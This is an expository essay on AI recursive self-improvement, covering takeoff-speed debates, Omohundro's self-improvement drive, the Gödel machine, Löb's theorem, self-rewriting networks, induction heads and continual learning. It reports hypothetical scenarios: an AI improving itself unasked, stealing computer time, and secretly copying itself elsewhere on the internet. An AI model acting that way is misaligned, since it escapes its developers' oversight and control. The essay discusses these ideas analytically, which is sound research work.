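The best reply is that an AI can still take the indirect route of improving the code around the weights and training a successor. Human developers have produced every leading model this way, even though they don't understand the weights well either. Another commenter compared the weights to compiled code, which people rarely edit by hand because they can change the source code and recompile it.

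The 2023 post accepts that AIs could help to produce better successors, but predicts that this would be slow and expensive. Training a leading model already cost tens of millions of dollars or more and took months. This is a good argument against an AI transforming itself overnight by retraining. It is an argument for a dedicated subsystem only if that subsystem could make sense of the weights. Such a subsystem would be very valuable, because it might replace a months-long training run with a direct edit.

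### Gradual automation or a sudden jump

Christiano expects self-improvement to arrive gradually, as ordinary research automation. In his view, AIs at first help with some parts of the work while people remain useful in others, so progress accelerates over years. AI-made improvements look like normal research results, and companies can share them as such. Eric Drexler's model of AI as a collection of services is broadly similar.

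In 2022, Christiano predicted that by the time AI was doubling the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, with $1 trillion as his median guess. He expected the AIs doing research to try lots of things and take small steps, while relying heavily on human oversight and on imitating humans.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting something sharper was that a small change in design can have a huge effect. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have, but far less than 10% of the impact on the world. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers do try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should grow more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that the example still shows what is possible, because evolution got from chimp-like minds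 to human ones by adding relatively few genes.

His other main reason was that recursive self-improvement has no human precedent. People have never had documentation of their own source code or been able to copy themselves and experiment on the copies. In his scenario, a lab first uses an AI on a dozen ordinary experiments. The next version works on its own design and becomes much better at rebuilding AIs. The lab gives it ten times the computing power, and it eventually builds a hidden copy of itself elsewhere on the internet.

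In 2013 Yudkowsky compared the possibilities for recursive self-improvement to a nuclear reactor. In a reactor, $k$ is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. For an AI, $k$ would measure how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

A self-improving AI could easily fall below 1. Suppose the return on its work grows only with the logarithm of the effort. An AI that puts 1,000 units of work into itself gets back about 6.908 units. If it reinvests those as well, its return rises to 6.915, and after that it hardly changes. Such an AI would satisfy all the premises of the sufficiency argument but soon almost stop improving.

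Christiano didn't think that passing $k = 1$ was the crucial event. Even very weak systems can have a $k$ above 1, he said, and the interesting question is how long each improvement takes. Yudkowsky's own example illustrates this well. The first artificial reactor to sustain itself, in Chicago in 1942, had a $k$ of 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled after

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.0006} \approx 1155$$

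generations. This took two minutes, because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late and slowed the whole process down. If the reactor had reached the same $k$ without the late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, which is 1,200 times as fast.

AI improvement also has slow and fast rounds. Training a new leading model takes months, but an agent can rewrite a prompt or a tool in minutes. Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff therefore depends on there being enough quick improvements. He suggested that an AI might make a lot of progress before it needed new chip factories, by rewriting its software and buying or stealing time on other computers. If most of the important gains require long training runs, Christiano's picture is more likely.

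So far, events look more like Christiano's picture. AI has taken over coding at Anthropic by doing more of the human programmers' work as it improved. This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it might seem, because his scenario also starts with AIs helping in a lab, and he said people would always be able to point to some earlier system afterwards as a precursor. A clearer test would be whether one AI's improvements to itself let it pull far ahead of everyone else's systems.

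### Would an AI improve itself without being asked?

An AI with the skill and the access still needs a reason to use them. For current systems, that is usually a developer's request. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AIs with goals would try to improve themselves even if no one asked them to. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

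A robot whose only goal is to play good chess has a reason to make its algorithms more efficient if it can get access to its source code, since this will lead to better chess. Nobody has to give it a separate desire for self-improvement. Omohundro thought that adding a "revulsion" to changing its own code wouldn't solve the problem. The changes would still help it win, so it would look for another way to get their benefits, such as building other systems, which is Armstrong's route again.

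If Omohundro is right, self-improvement doesn't need a dedicated motive any more than it needs a dedicated module. But he assumes that the AI has lasting goals and plans ahead to achieve them. A model that answers one question and stops has no long-term goal that an upgrade would help it achieve. The AI also has to recognise that it can change its own design, and expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. For example, a chess robot with a game in five minutes would have good reason not to rewrite its search algorithm.

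Omohundro's argument also assumes that the improved AI will still pursue the original goal. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, thinks the argument fails here. An AI that builds a more capable AI faces the same danger as people who do so, since the new AI may have different goals and the power to pursue them. Copying the goal exactly might not help. If the first AI's goal is to maximise the number of paper clips that it makes itself, the new AI's goal will be to maximise the number that the new AI makes, and the two will compete for steel.

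Salib distinguishes three abilities: improving oneself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and making sure that the successor shares one's goals. An AI with only the first ability would go ahead and improve itself. An AI that also recognised the danger, but couldn't make sure its successor shared its goals, would have good reason to stop. Salib expects most AIs to pass through this second stage, because human-level intelligence seems more than enough to see the danger but has not been enough to solve the problem. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time around human level, at least if the decision is left to the AIs.

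The problem may be easier for AIs to solve than for people, because two similar neural networks probably have more in common with each other than either has with a human. The danger also depends on the kind of change. Retraining the weights could alter an AI's goals, but giving it a faster computer or a better search tool probably wouldn't. An AI with the worry Salib describes could stick to the safer improvements. Turchin likewise expects AIs to prefer gradual changes to revolutionary ones.

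Salib's claim also depends on the AIs getting their way, which is a big condition. As long as developers decide what to train next, an AI only has to be good at AI research and do the research it is given, and it doesn't need any drive to improve itself.

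## Must the part that improves be separate from the part that is improved?

An AI that works on its own design is both the improver and the system that changes. A designer could avoid this circle by giving the AI a separate improver that stays fixed while the rest changes, but a fixed improver may eventually limit the whole system. Researchers have therefore designed systems that can change their own improver. These designs show that the improver doesn't have to be separate, although each still keeps something fixed.

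### The regress

If a chess program learns by a fixed rule, a programmer could write a second program to improve that rule. But the second program would have its own fixed method, and so would a third program that improved the second. Each added program may raise the limit on what the system can learn, but nothing improves the last one.

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) describe this problem for neural networks in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*. In one existing design, a "slow" network continually rewrites the weights of a "fast" one as data comes in, but the slow network's weights don't change after training. Researchers had earlier added another network above it to rewrite those weights. Irie and colleagues point out that "such a hierarchy has no end", because the highest network always has fixed weights. Lenat avoided such a hierarchy in EURISKO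 by letting heuristics edit one another.

How much a fixed top level matters depends on what it keeps from changing. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, discusses a bad case, Marcus Hutter's method of searching for provably fast programs. On large enough problems, the method is almost as fast as the best program it could find. But the search adds a constant overhead, which Schmidhuber says typically slows the method by a factor of far more than $10^{1000}$. The method can never reduce this overhead because its search program can't change.

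A computer's processor is fixed, but it can run any program, so software can improve enormously without a new processor. Similarly, a fixed part of an AI does little to limit the AI's improvement if the important parts can still change.

### A step size that improves along with the solution

One way to avoid adding levels is to store the improver's settings with the thing it improves. Some evolutionary search methods, called self-adaptive evolution strategies, do this.

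Suppose a program is searching for the number 10, starting from 0. Each candidate consists of a position $x$ and a step size $s$, which starts at 1. In every round the current candidate has two offspring. One gets half its parent's step size and the other gets double. Each offspring then moves by its new step size multiplied by a random number $z$:

$$x' = x + s'z$$

The program keeps whichever offspring lands closer to 10. To keep the sums simple, the random number here is 1 every time.

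| Round | Parent | Offspring with half the step | Offspring with double the step | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (step 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 2 (step 2) |
| 2 | 2 (step 2) | 3 | 6 | 6 (step 4) |
| 3 | 6 (step 4) | 8 | 14 | 8 (step 2) |
| 4 | 8 (step 2) | 9 | 12 | 9 (step 1) |
| 5 | 9 (step 1) | 9.5 | 11 | 9.5 (step 0.5) |

The steps get longer while the target is far away and shorter as the search nears it. A program with a fixed step of 1 would have reached only 5 after the same five rounds.

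The program compares only positions, and no part of it evaluates step sizes. A good step size still tends to be kept because it is stored with the position it produced. With real random numbers, a bad step size will sometimes produce a better position by chance and be kept, so the method works only on average.

The rules for making offspring and choosing between them stay fixed. A programmer could also store the factor of 2 with each candidate and let it vary, but that would require another rule for varying the factor. The regress remains, but it matters less because the fixed rules no longer limit the search to one step size.

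### Any program can have its own code

An evolution strategy of this kind changes only one or two numbers in its own method, whereas a program that redesigns itself needs access to all of its code. This might seem to require something special, because if a program contained a complete copy of itself, that copy would have to contain another, and so on forever.

In 1938, the mathematician Stephen Kleene published his recursion theorem, which shows that for anything a program can do with the text of a program, someone can write a program that does it with its own text. For example, a program can count the characters in its own code without opening the file that contains it.

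The trick is to use the same text twice, once as an instruction and once as material for the instruction to work on. It also works in English:

> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Following this instruction produces an exact copy of it. Programmers call a program that prints its own code a "quine", and they can write one in any general-purpose programming language. Most programs don't need this technique, because they can read the file in which they are stored. So a self-improving AI doesn't need a dedicated subsystem to access itself.

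However, a program that has its own code may not be able to work out how that code will behave. Rice's theorem shows that no single method can correctly determine from the text of every program whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property, such as always giving the right answer. A program may still be able to determine this in many particular cases, as human programmers do.

A close relative of Kleene's theorem limits what a fixed improver can do. If a mechanical procedure turns every program into another program, as an automatic improver might, there is always at least one program whose behaviour it doesn't change. No fixed procedure can therefore improve every program's behaviour. The limit is mild, since a program whose behaviour stays the same may be useless anyway, and the procedure might still make it run faster.

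### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber used self-description to design a program that can rewrite all of its own software, including the part that finds the rewrites. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The design is theoretical, and nobody has built a complete version.

The machine starts with an initial problem solver, which does the ordinary work and can be any existing learning program. It also has a utility function, which defines success. A typical one is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its running time $T$:

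$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $E$ means the expected value, given the machine's current state and its surroundings.

The machine also has axioms, which are statements it treats as true without proof. They describe how the hardware gets from one step to the next, what resources each operation uses, which inputs count as rewards, and whatever the designer knows about the environment. They also include the machine's initial code. The last part is a proof searcher, which uses the axioms to look for useful rewrites.

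The machine then works like this:

1. The problem solver gets on with its task while the proof searcher runs alongside it.
2. The proof searcher generates a possible rewrite, which is itself a small program, and tries to prove that running it at a particular time would lead to higher utility than leaving the software as it is.
3. If it finds a proof, a checking routine makes sure that there is still time to switch.
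4. The machine runs the rewrite, which can replace any of the software, including the problem solver, the axioms and the proof searcher.

The theorem in step 2 has the form

$$u(\text{switch at time } t) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t)$$

If the machine doesn't switch to a rewrite, it keeps searching and might find a better one later. It therefore switches only if it can prove that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every switch is the best available choice relative to the axioms, provided they are consistent.

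He answers the regress with the same inequality. Each rewrite affects all later rewrites, so a proof that it raises total future utility must account for them. The machine doesn't need one level for improving the solver, another for improving the improver, and so on, because one proof covers them all.

The initial proof searcher is crude. It tries small programs that generate proofs, and gives more time to those the designer considered more likely to work. In the tenth phase of the search, for example, a program with a prior probability of 1/8 gets $2^{10}/8 = 128$ steps, and one with a probability of 1/512 gets only 2. These programs can build a proof only through six permitted instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of logic, so they can't insert a false result. Rewriting the instructions would also require a proof. This protects the machine against tricks like the one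 used by EURISKO's heuristic H59, which gave itself credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

A Gödel machine therefore starts with a dedicated subsystem, a proof searcher that its designer builds only to find improvements. But the machine can change the searcher as freely as any other part, and Schmidhuber expected it to speed up parts of the searcher or reorder the proofs it tries. The machine could even delete the searcher. For example, if the highest reward came from pressing a lever as fast as possible forever, the machine might do better without a program that took time to look for proofs.

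The proof searcher might not have to be a separate part even at the start. The machine needs some way to find its first proof, but a problem solver already good at proving things about programs could perhaps find it as part of its ordinary work.

### Why provable improvements are rare

The Gödel machine is very cautious because it must prove that a rewrite is useful before making it. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so there may be helpful rewrites that the machine can never prove useful and therefore cannot make. It also cannot make any rewrite whose proof would take too long to find.

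Schmidhuber wasn't very worried about this. If no proof exists that a change is useful, he wrote, "then humans cannot do much either." This seems wrong about how people improve things, since nearly every advance in AI has come from changes that nobody had first proved useful. Lenat couldn't have proved that EURISKO's fleet would win at Traveller, and AI developers adopt new training methods because they work well in experiments.

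AI systems now prove very difficult theorems, which mostly answers another common objection at the time, that computers couldn't prove interesting theorems without human help. Writing down the axioms is the harder problem. The proof for a rewrite that makes a subroutine twice as fast without changing its results may need little more than facts about the code and the hardware. But to prove that a new training method would make a chatbot more useful, the machine would need axioms about what people will ask and which answers will help them. The design allows for uncertainty, since the axioms can describe a range of possible environments, but nobody knows how to describe human users precisely enough for such a proof.

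Later systems also have an editable improver, and they evaluate changes by testing them. Hyperagents, for example, combines the task agent and its improver in a single program that can edit itself.

### Can a machine trust its successor?

A machine that relies on proof faces a further problem in replacing itself with a successor that reasons equally well. Suppose the machine acts only on statements it has proved in some formal system, and the successor would act on its own proofs in the same system. Before handing over control, the machine must prove that everything the successor proves will be true.

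Löb's theorem, named after the logician Martin Löb, is the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) gives it in this form:

$$\Box(\Box\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi) \Rightarrow \Box\varphi$$

The box means "the system can prove". If the system can prove that a proof of $\varphi$ would make $\varphi$ true, then it can prove $\varphi$. For example, if it could prove that any proof it gave of 1 = 2 would be correct, it could prove that 1 = 2. So a consistent system can't certify all of its own proofs in advance, and the machine can't certify those of a successor that uses the same system. The LessWrong forum's glossary entry *tiling agents* calls this failure of trust the "Löbian obstacle".

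*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the same formal system the machine uses. The assistant reports that it has proved a statement the machine must establish before it can act. The machine can establish that the assistant follows the rules perfectly, but it still can't conclude that the statement is true. It has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though the proof is certain to pass.

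The designer can easily solve this version of the problem by programming the machine to treat "someone has proved this" as equivalent to "this is true" when it decides whether to act. But this doesn't work for a successor that acts independently, because the machine then has to approve all of the successor's future judgements at once. A machine deciding whether to rewrite its own reasoning has the same problem with its later self.

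A machine can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but if every generation does this, each can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless series of agents whose power never falls below a set level. Weaver calls these constructions clever but nonstandard, and offers a nonstandard one of his own.

An agent can also trust its future versions too easily. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that some simple approaches let an agent put off an important task forever. For example, an agent that has to press a button at some point might reason each day that tomorrow's version of itself will press it, and so never press it.

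Weaver also suggests the simpler solution of restricting which parts of its own code the machine may rewrite. The machine could freely redesign the part that proves theorems, while the part that acts on them stayed the same. This is a theoretical reason for keeping two parts separate, but the fixed part is the one that decides what to do, and the improver can still be rewritten. Lenat's protected code in EURISKO had a similar role.

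Others have defended a fixed part because it would make safety easier to prove. In the comments on *seeking collaborators*, a forum post about this kind of research, one person preferred work that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm while the rest of the AI becomes very powerful. A reply said that the Löbian approach had lost its appeal because results about probabilistic reasoning could be strong enough and looked less suspicious.

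Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch some results for such agents. Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its entire plan of behaviour at once, in a world that rewards it only for what it does, not for how it thinks. This agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it can choose the behaviour a modified version would have shown.

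Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, since no realistic agent could plan for every situation in advance. Their first theorem about agents that decide one situation at a time assumes, roughly, that the agent's separate decisions already fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". Both theorems also leave out the main reason an AI might rewrite itself, which is to think better than it can now.

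Löb's theorem is a much smaller obstacle to self-improvement than to proving that self-improvement is safe. AI companies already build new models without proof that they will reason correctly, and an AI could do the same. But it couldn't guarantee, at least by the methods above, that its successors would keep its safeguards.

### Networks that rewrite their own weights

In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber had also proposed a way to merge the improver with the rest of a neural network. As Irie and colleagues describe it, his network had special inputs and outputs through which it could read and change its own weights. Each weight had a numbered address, and the network changed one weight at a time.

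The version that Irie and colleagues built in 2022 changes many weights at once. Its weights form a grid of numbers, or matrix, $W$. When an input arrives, the matrix produces four things: an ordinary output, a "key" $k$, a "query" and a learning rate $\beta$. The key picks out what to change. The network then uses the matrix again to calculate $\bar{v}$, its current response to the key, and $v$, the response to the query, which will serve as the new response to the key. It updates the matrix like this:

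$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)(v_t - \bar{v}_t) \otimes \phi(k_t)$$

The term $\sigma(\beta_t)$ is between 0 and 1 and controls how far the response moves towards its new value. The operation $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one list by every number in another, so two short lists produce a change for every number in the grid. The function $\phi$ only rescales the key. Because $W$ produces all the inputs to this update, each change to $W$ can also affect how the network makes its next change.

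Irie and colleagues compared this network with DeltaNet, in which a separate, fixed set of slow weights produces the changes. This comparison is close to a direct test of whether the improver should be separate. They gave both networks three kinds of task. In the first, the networks learned to sort images into five classes from five examples of each. The second was similar, but the type of image changed without warning partway through. In the third, the networks played six video games, and the final test used levels they had not seen in training.

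| Test | DeltaNet (separate) | Self-rewriting network (merged) |
|---|---|---|
| Image sorting, five examples per class | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Image sorting after a sudden change | 50.4% | 53.3% |
| Six games, new levels (score) | 18.6 | 20.0 |

The merged design did slightly worse on the fixed task and slightly better on those that required more adaptation. The difference in the games is smaller than the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance. Being able to change weights clearly helped, since a version of the self-rewriting network without this ability scored only 15.3 in the games. Merging the improver with the rest seems to have done little harm, but it didn't bring a large gain.

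These networks were still a long way from recursive self-improvement. An ordinary training process set their initial weights, and so determined how they would begin to change themselves. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which uses the same kind of network, describes the initial weights as encoding a "seed self-modification algorithm". In the games, the network also lost all its changes after each episode, so later episodes couldn't build on them. Irie and colleagues said they still needed to design tasks that would measure self-improvement specifically.

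### Removing the outside training process

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, tried to do without the outside training process. They started with a network that had random weights and could change all of them. After it had run for a while, they added the changed version to a collection, from which they chose the next version to run, favoring those that had earned more reward. The networks made all the changes themselves, and only the rule for choosing which version to run was outside them.

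The first test was a slot machine with two arms, one that always paid out and one that never did. After about 40 rounds of change and selection, the network always chose the arm that paid. A simpler method, which made random changes of a fixed kind and kept the best result, did equally well.

The self-changing network did better on a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. It improved faster than the method with random changes, even though the researchers had tuned the size of those changes. Kirsch and Schmidhuber think the selection rule favoured networks that were good at changing themselves, as well as networks that were good at balancing. If so, the mechanism is the same as in the evolution strategy, where good step sizes survived along with good positions. The experiments were very small, though, and the best network balanced the pole for only about 100 time steps.

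As in the evolution strategy, the selection rule stayed fixed. Kirsch and Schmidhuber admit that one could call it a minimal optimiser. The rule never proposes a change, so it isn't an improver in the full sense, but without it the networks would not have tended to get better.

They also show that a network doesn't need to change its weights to get the same effect. Suppose a large network has fixed weights and a memory that it can rewrite. It could store a smaller network's weights in that memory, carry out the smaller network's calculations, and update the stored weights exactly as the smaller network would. From the outside, the two would behave identically. So in principle a frozen model with enough memory can learn, and get better at learning, in every way that a self-rewriting network can. The large network still needs suitable fixed weights to begin with, and the argument doesn't guarantee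 that ordinary training would find them.

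## Can an AI learn without a part built for learning?

Ordinary training produces networks that can learn even after their weights are frozen. If someone shows a chatbot five invented product codes and explains what each one means, it can often work out the meaning of a sixth. In this process, called in-context learning, a model uses material in its input to get better at a task without changing its weights. Nobody designed a part of the model to do this. But a chatbot that learns the codes in one conversation has to learn them again in the next, and some researchers think this lack of lasting learning is a major obstacle to AI progress.

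### Three places to keep a lesson

Suppose an agent that answers a shop's emails learns that refunds over £500 need a manager's approval. It could store that lesson in any of three places.

| Where the lesson is | How it gets there | How long it lasts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working input | The model reads it during the task | Until the conversation ends | Space is limited and long inputs are expensive |
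| Written memory, such as notes and skill files | The agent or its harness saves it as text or code | Until someone deletes the file | The agent has to find it and use it properly |
| Weights | An outside training process adjusts them | Until later training overwrites it | Training is slow and can damage other abilities |

A skill file contains instructions for one kind of job, and sometimes code the agent can run. Written memory mostly works through the model's working input, because the model has to read a note before the note can affect what it does.

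In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) classify self-improvement by when the benefit arrives. If the shop's agent handles the next large refund correctly, they count that as learning during use. If the shop sends its emails to a developer, who uses them to train next year's model, they count the improvement as part of training. Both routes can contribute to recursive self-improvement.

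An agent can keep a record without learning from it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many tests mostly measure whether a model can look things up, because they give it a history of past conversations and then ask questions about it. An agent could quote last month's email about refunds and still approve the next £600 refund by itself. An agent that made better decisions after getting feedback on its earlier ones would be better evidence of learning.

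### Frozen networks that learn by trial and error

Two research teams showed in 2016 that a network with frozen weights can learn by trial and error. Both used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a set of numbers from each step to the next. These numbers act as a short-term memory and keep changing while the weights stay fixed.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) first trained a network on a two-armed slot machine, where each arm had its own unknown chance of paying out. The network played 20,000 games of 100 pulls, with new odds in each game, while an ordinary training program adjusted its weights. At every pull, the network's input included its last choice and the resulting reward. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new machines.

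The frozen network lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard methods people designed for this kind of problem, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this particular problem. When the researchers left the reward out of its input, the network did no better than chance, so it was learning from the results of its pulls.

The method inside the network can also differ from the method that trained it. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on machines whose two arms were linked, so that if one paid out 30% of the time, the other paid out 70%. Every pull therefore gives information about both arms. Thompson sampling and UCB don't use this link, but a network trained on these machines can.

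*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) describes the same arrangement as a fast learner inside a slow one. The slow learner is the training program, which sets the network's weights. The weights contain the fast learner's method, and the network's short-term memory holds what the fast learner has learned so far. On machines with 10 arms and 100 pulls, the network earned an average of 83.5, compared with 82.8 for an approximate version of the Gittins index and 49.9 for random choices. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned less than the Gittins approximation, 438.9 compared with 463.7.

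Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index's choices, and it performed just as well as the index. So the network could hold a better learning method than the one the slow learner had found. The fast learner couldn't improve its own method because it had no way to change the weights that contained it.

These teams set up the training so that a network could do well only by learning within each game. Language models also learn in context, even though they train mostly by predicting ordinary text.

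### A step of learning inside one layer

Today's language models are transformers, networks that rely on an operation called attention. At each position in the text, attention scores how well that position matches earlier ones, then adds up information from the earlier positions in proportion to their scores. In a simplified version called linear attention, a single layer can do the same calculation as one step of gradient descent, the method that training programs use to adjust weights.

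A model might have to learn a rule from two examples, where the input (1, 0) has the value 2 and the input (0, 1) has the value 3. It then has to predict the value of (1, 1).

Gradient descent would learn a pair of weights, $w$, and predict by multiplying each weight by the matching part of the input and adding the results. It measures the error on the examples like this:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

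If both weights start at zero, both predictions are 0, which is too low by 2 and by 3. The gradient gives the direction in which the error rises fastest:

$$\nabla L = -2\,(1, 0) - 3\,(0, 1) = (-2, -3)$$

With a step size of 1, gradient descent moves the weights by this amount in the opposite direction, to (2, 3). With the new weights, the prediction for (1, 1) is $2 + 3 = 5$.

Linear attention reaches the result without calculating new weights. It multiplies (1, 1) by each example's input to get a matching score, then adds up the values, weighted by their scores.

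| Example input | Value | Match with (1, 1) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| | | **Total** | **5** |

The two calculations always agree when the weights start at zero, because they are the same sum in a different order. For a new input $x$ and a step size $\eta$, both give

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x)$$

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out weights that make an attention layer carry out one step of gradient descent. They then trained layers on random problems of the same kind. The trained layers made almost exactly the same predictions as that step. Their weights also matched the ones the team had worked out, after allowing for different ways of writing the same calculation.

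Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that if the examples come from random straight-line rules with some noise, a single layer of linear attention can't do better on average than one step of gradient descent. So training that finds the best possible layer will produce a small learning algorithm, even if no one designed it.

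They also showed that when the true rule is a complicated curve, the best single layer still takes one step towards a straight line, because it can't use the more complex pattern. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a stack of these layers behaves like several steps of gradient descent, and can learn to take better steps than plain gradient descent does.

Real language models use a different form of attention and have many other layers between the attention layers. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

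### Induction heads

Researchers have found a different mechanism inside language models. A transformer has many attention heads, units that each perform attention in their own way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines pairs of heads that work together to continue a pattern.

Suppose a story introduces a character called Marlo Quennick, a name that wasn't in the model's training data. One head adds a kind of label to "Quennick", recording that "Marlo" came just before it. When "Marlo" appears again, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses that label to find "Quennick" and makes the model more likely to predict it. The induction head follows a rule that works for any pair of words, so the name doesn't need to have appeared in training.

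Induction heads appear quite suddenly. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much better each model predicted the 500th token (a word or part of a word) of a text than the 50th. Most of this advantage developed during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. Models with only one layer didn't show this change, because the mechanism needs heads in two different layers. When the researchers altered the design so that induction heads could form at a different time, the jump in in-context learning moved too.

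Switching off induction heads directly in small models also reduced in-context learning a lot, which is good evidence that the heads cause much of it. For large models the evidence is mostly correlational, so other mechanisms could produce much of their in-context learning.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) identified three smaller circuits that have to come together for a head to form, which helps explain why the change is so sudden. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified transformer the time until a head appears grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length would make it take about four times as long.

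Whether an induction head is a dedicated subsystem for learning depends on what counts as one. If the subsystem has to be built for learning by design, an induction head doesn't qualify, because engineers built attention heads as general-purpose parts that training can use in many ways.

An induction head fits much better as a specialised structure that arose in training, because researchers can find it, describe what it does and switch it off. It is less clearly dedicated to learning. Olsson and colleagues found that the same heads also seem to take part in much more abstract kinds of pattern matching, so they could, like the brain's face region, do other work as well. If "subsystem" can also cover processes outside the AI, the training process that produced the heads counts, but every neural network has such a process.

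It seems fair to call an induction head a small subsystem for learning within a text. It isn't a subsystem for self-improvement, because the model doesn't keep what it learned this way after the text ends. Induction heads also show that a model can learn even if its developer leaves out a learning module. Text often repeats names and patterns, so training a model to predict text rewards it for learning as it reads.

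### The case for lasting learning

An agent can try something within a conversation, see the result and change its approach. But it can't keep the improvement through in-context learning alone, and keeping improvements is one of the four jobs in every round of self-improvement. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their lives before the illness but cannot form new long-term memories.

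The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the capacity to learn would have to be part of a generally intelligent system's core design, not added later. By contrast, Eric Drexler treated learning and competence as separable in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute.

Today's models fit Bostrom's description in some ways. Learning is central to how developers make them, since nearly everything a model can do comes from training, and in-context learning uses the same attention layers as the rest of the model's work. But developers usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so Bostrom's point is an argument for a dedicated part only if the finished AI has to keep learning the way it did during training.

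Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), thinks an AI has to keep learning all the time. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that the term "continual learning" shouldn't be necessary, because "All learning is continual. It's not a special phase." He and Javed, his former student, base this on what they call the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent knows is an approximation that it has to keep updating.

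The usual objection to updating a network continually is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new destroys older abilities. Sutton called this "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he and his colleagues developed. He and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continually, so they have a stake in being right. Their view is about all of intelligence, and they don't claim self-improvement needs a special module. If all learning should be continual, it would be odd to confine it to one part of the AI.

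The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a more practical case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). He estimates that AI labs use around 30% to 50% of their computing power to run models for users, and this work hardly improves the models. He thinks this wastes the most useful information available, because only this work shows what people want from a model and which mistakes it tends to make. However much a model learned during a conversation, it would lose all of it at the end unless someone could get that learning into the weights.

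Patel also thinks some skills are impossible to teach in advance. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same programming problem and see which attempts work, but can't rerun an election or the first ten years of a company a thousand times. An AI would have to learn these skills from a small amount of real experience.

### What long inputs can do

One reply is that a model doesn't need to change its weights if its input can hold everything it has to remember. Patel raises this reply himself. People often say that new employees take about six months to become productive, and a model might be able to fit six months of work into its input.

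Patel's main objection is the cost. A version of the Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights got its training from about 15 trillion tokens. Each weight takes up 16 bits, so the model stores very little for each token of training:

$$\frac{70 \times 10^9 \times 16}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.075 \text{ bits}$$

When the same model reads a token in its input, it stores 320 kilobytes, about 35 million times as much. At that rate, an input would take up more memory than the model's weights before it reached half a million tokens. Better designs can reduce this a lot, and Patel doesn't think network design is the main obstacle. But he also argues that compression helps learning. A person who gets better at a job usually remembers a few important lessons and forgets most of the details.

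*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works in practice. It covers six kinds of work, including programming, sales forecasting and poker, each with a series of related problems. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose tables have confusing names and whose prices are in different units. An agent that remembers how the database works can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

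To separate learning from ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system both with its memory and with a fresh start on every problem. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement it had achieved:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with memory} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

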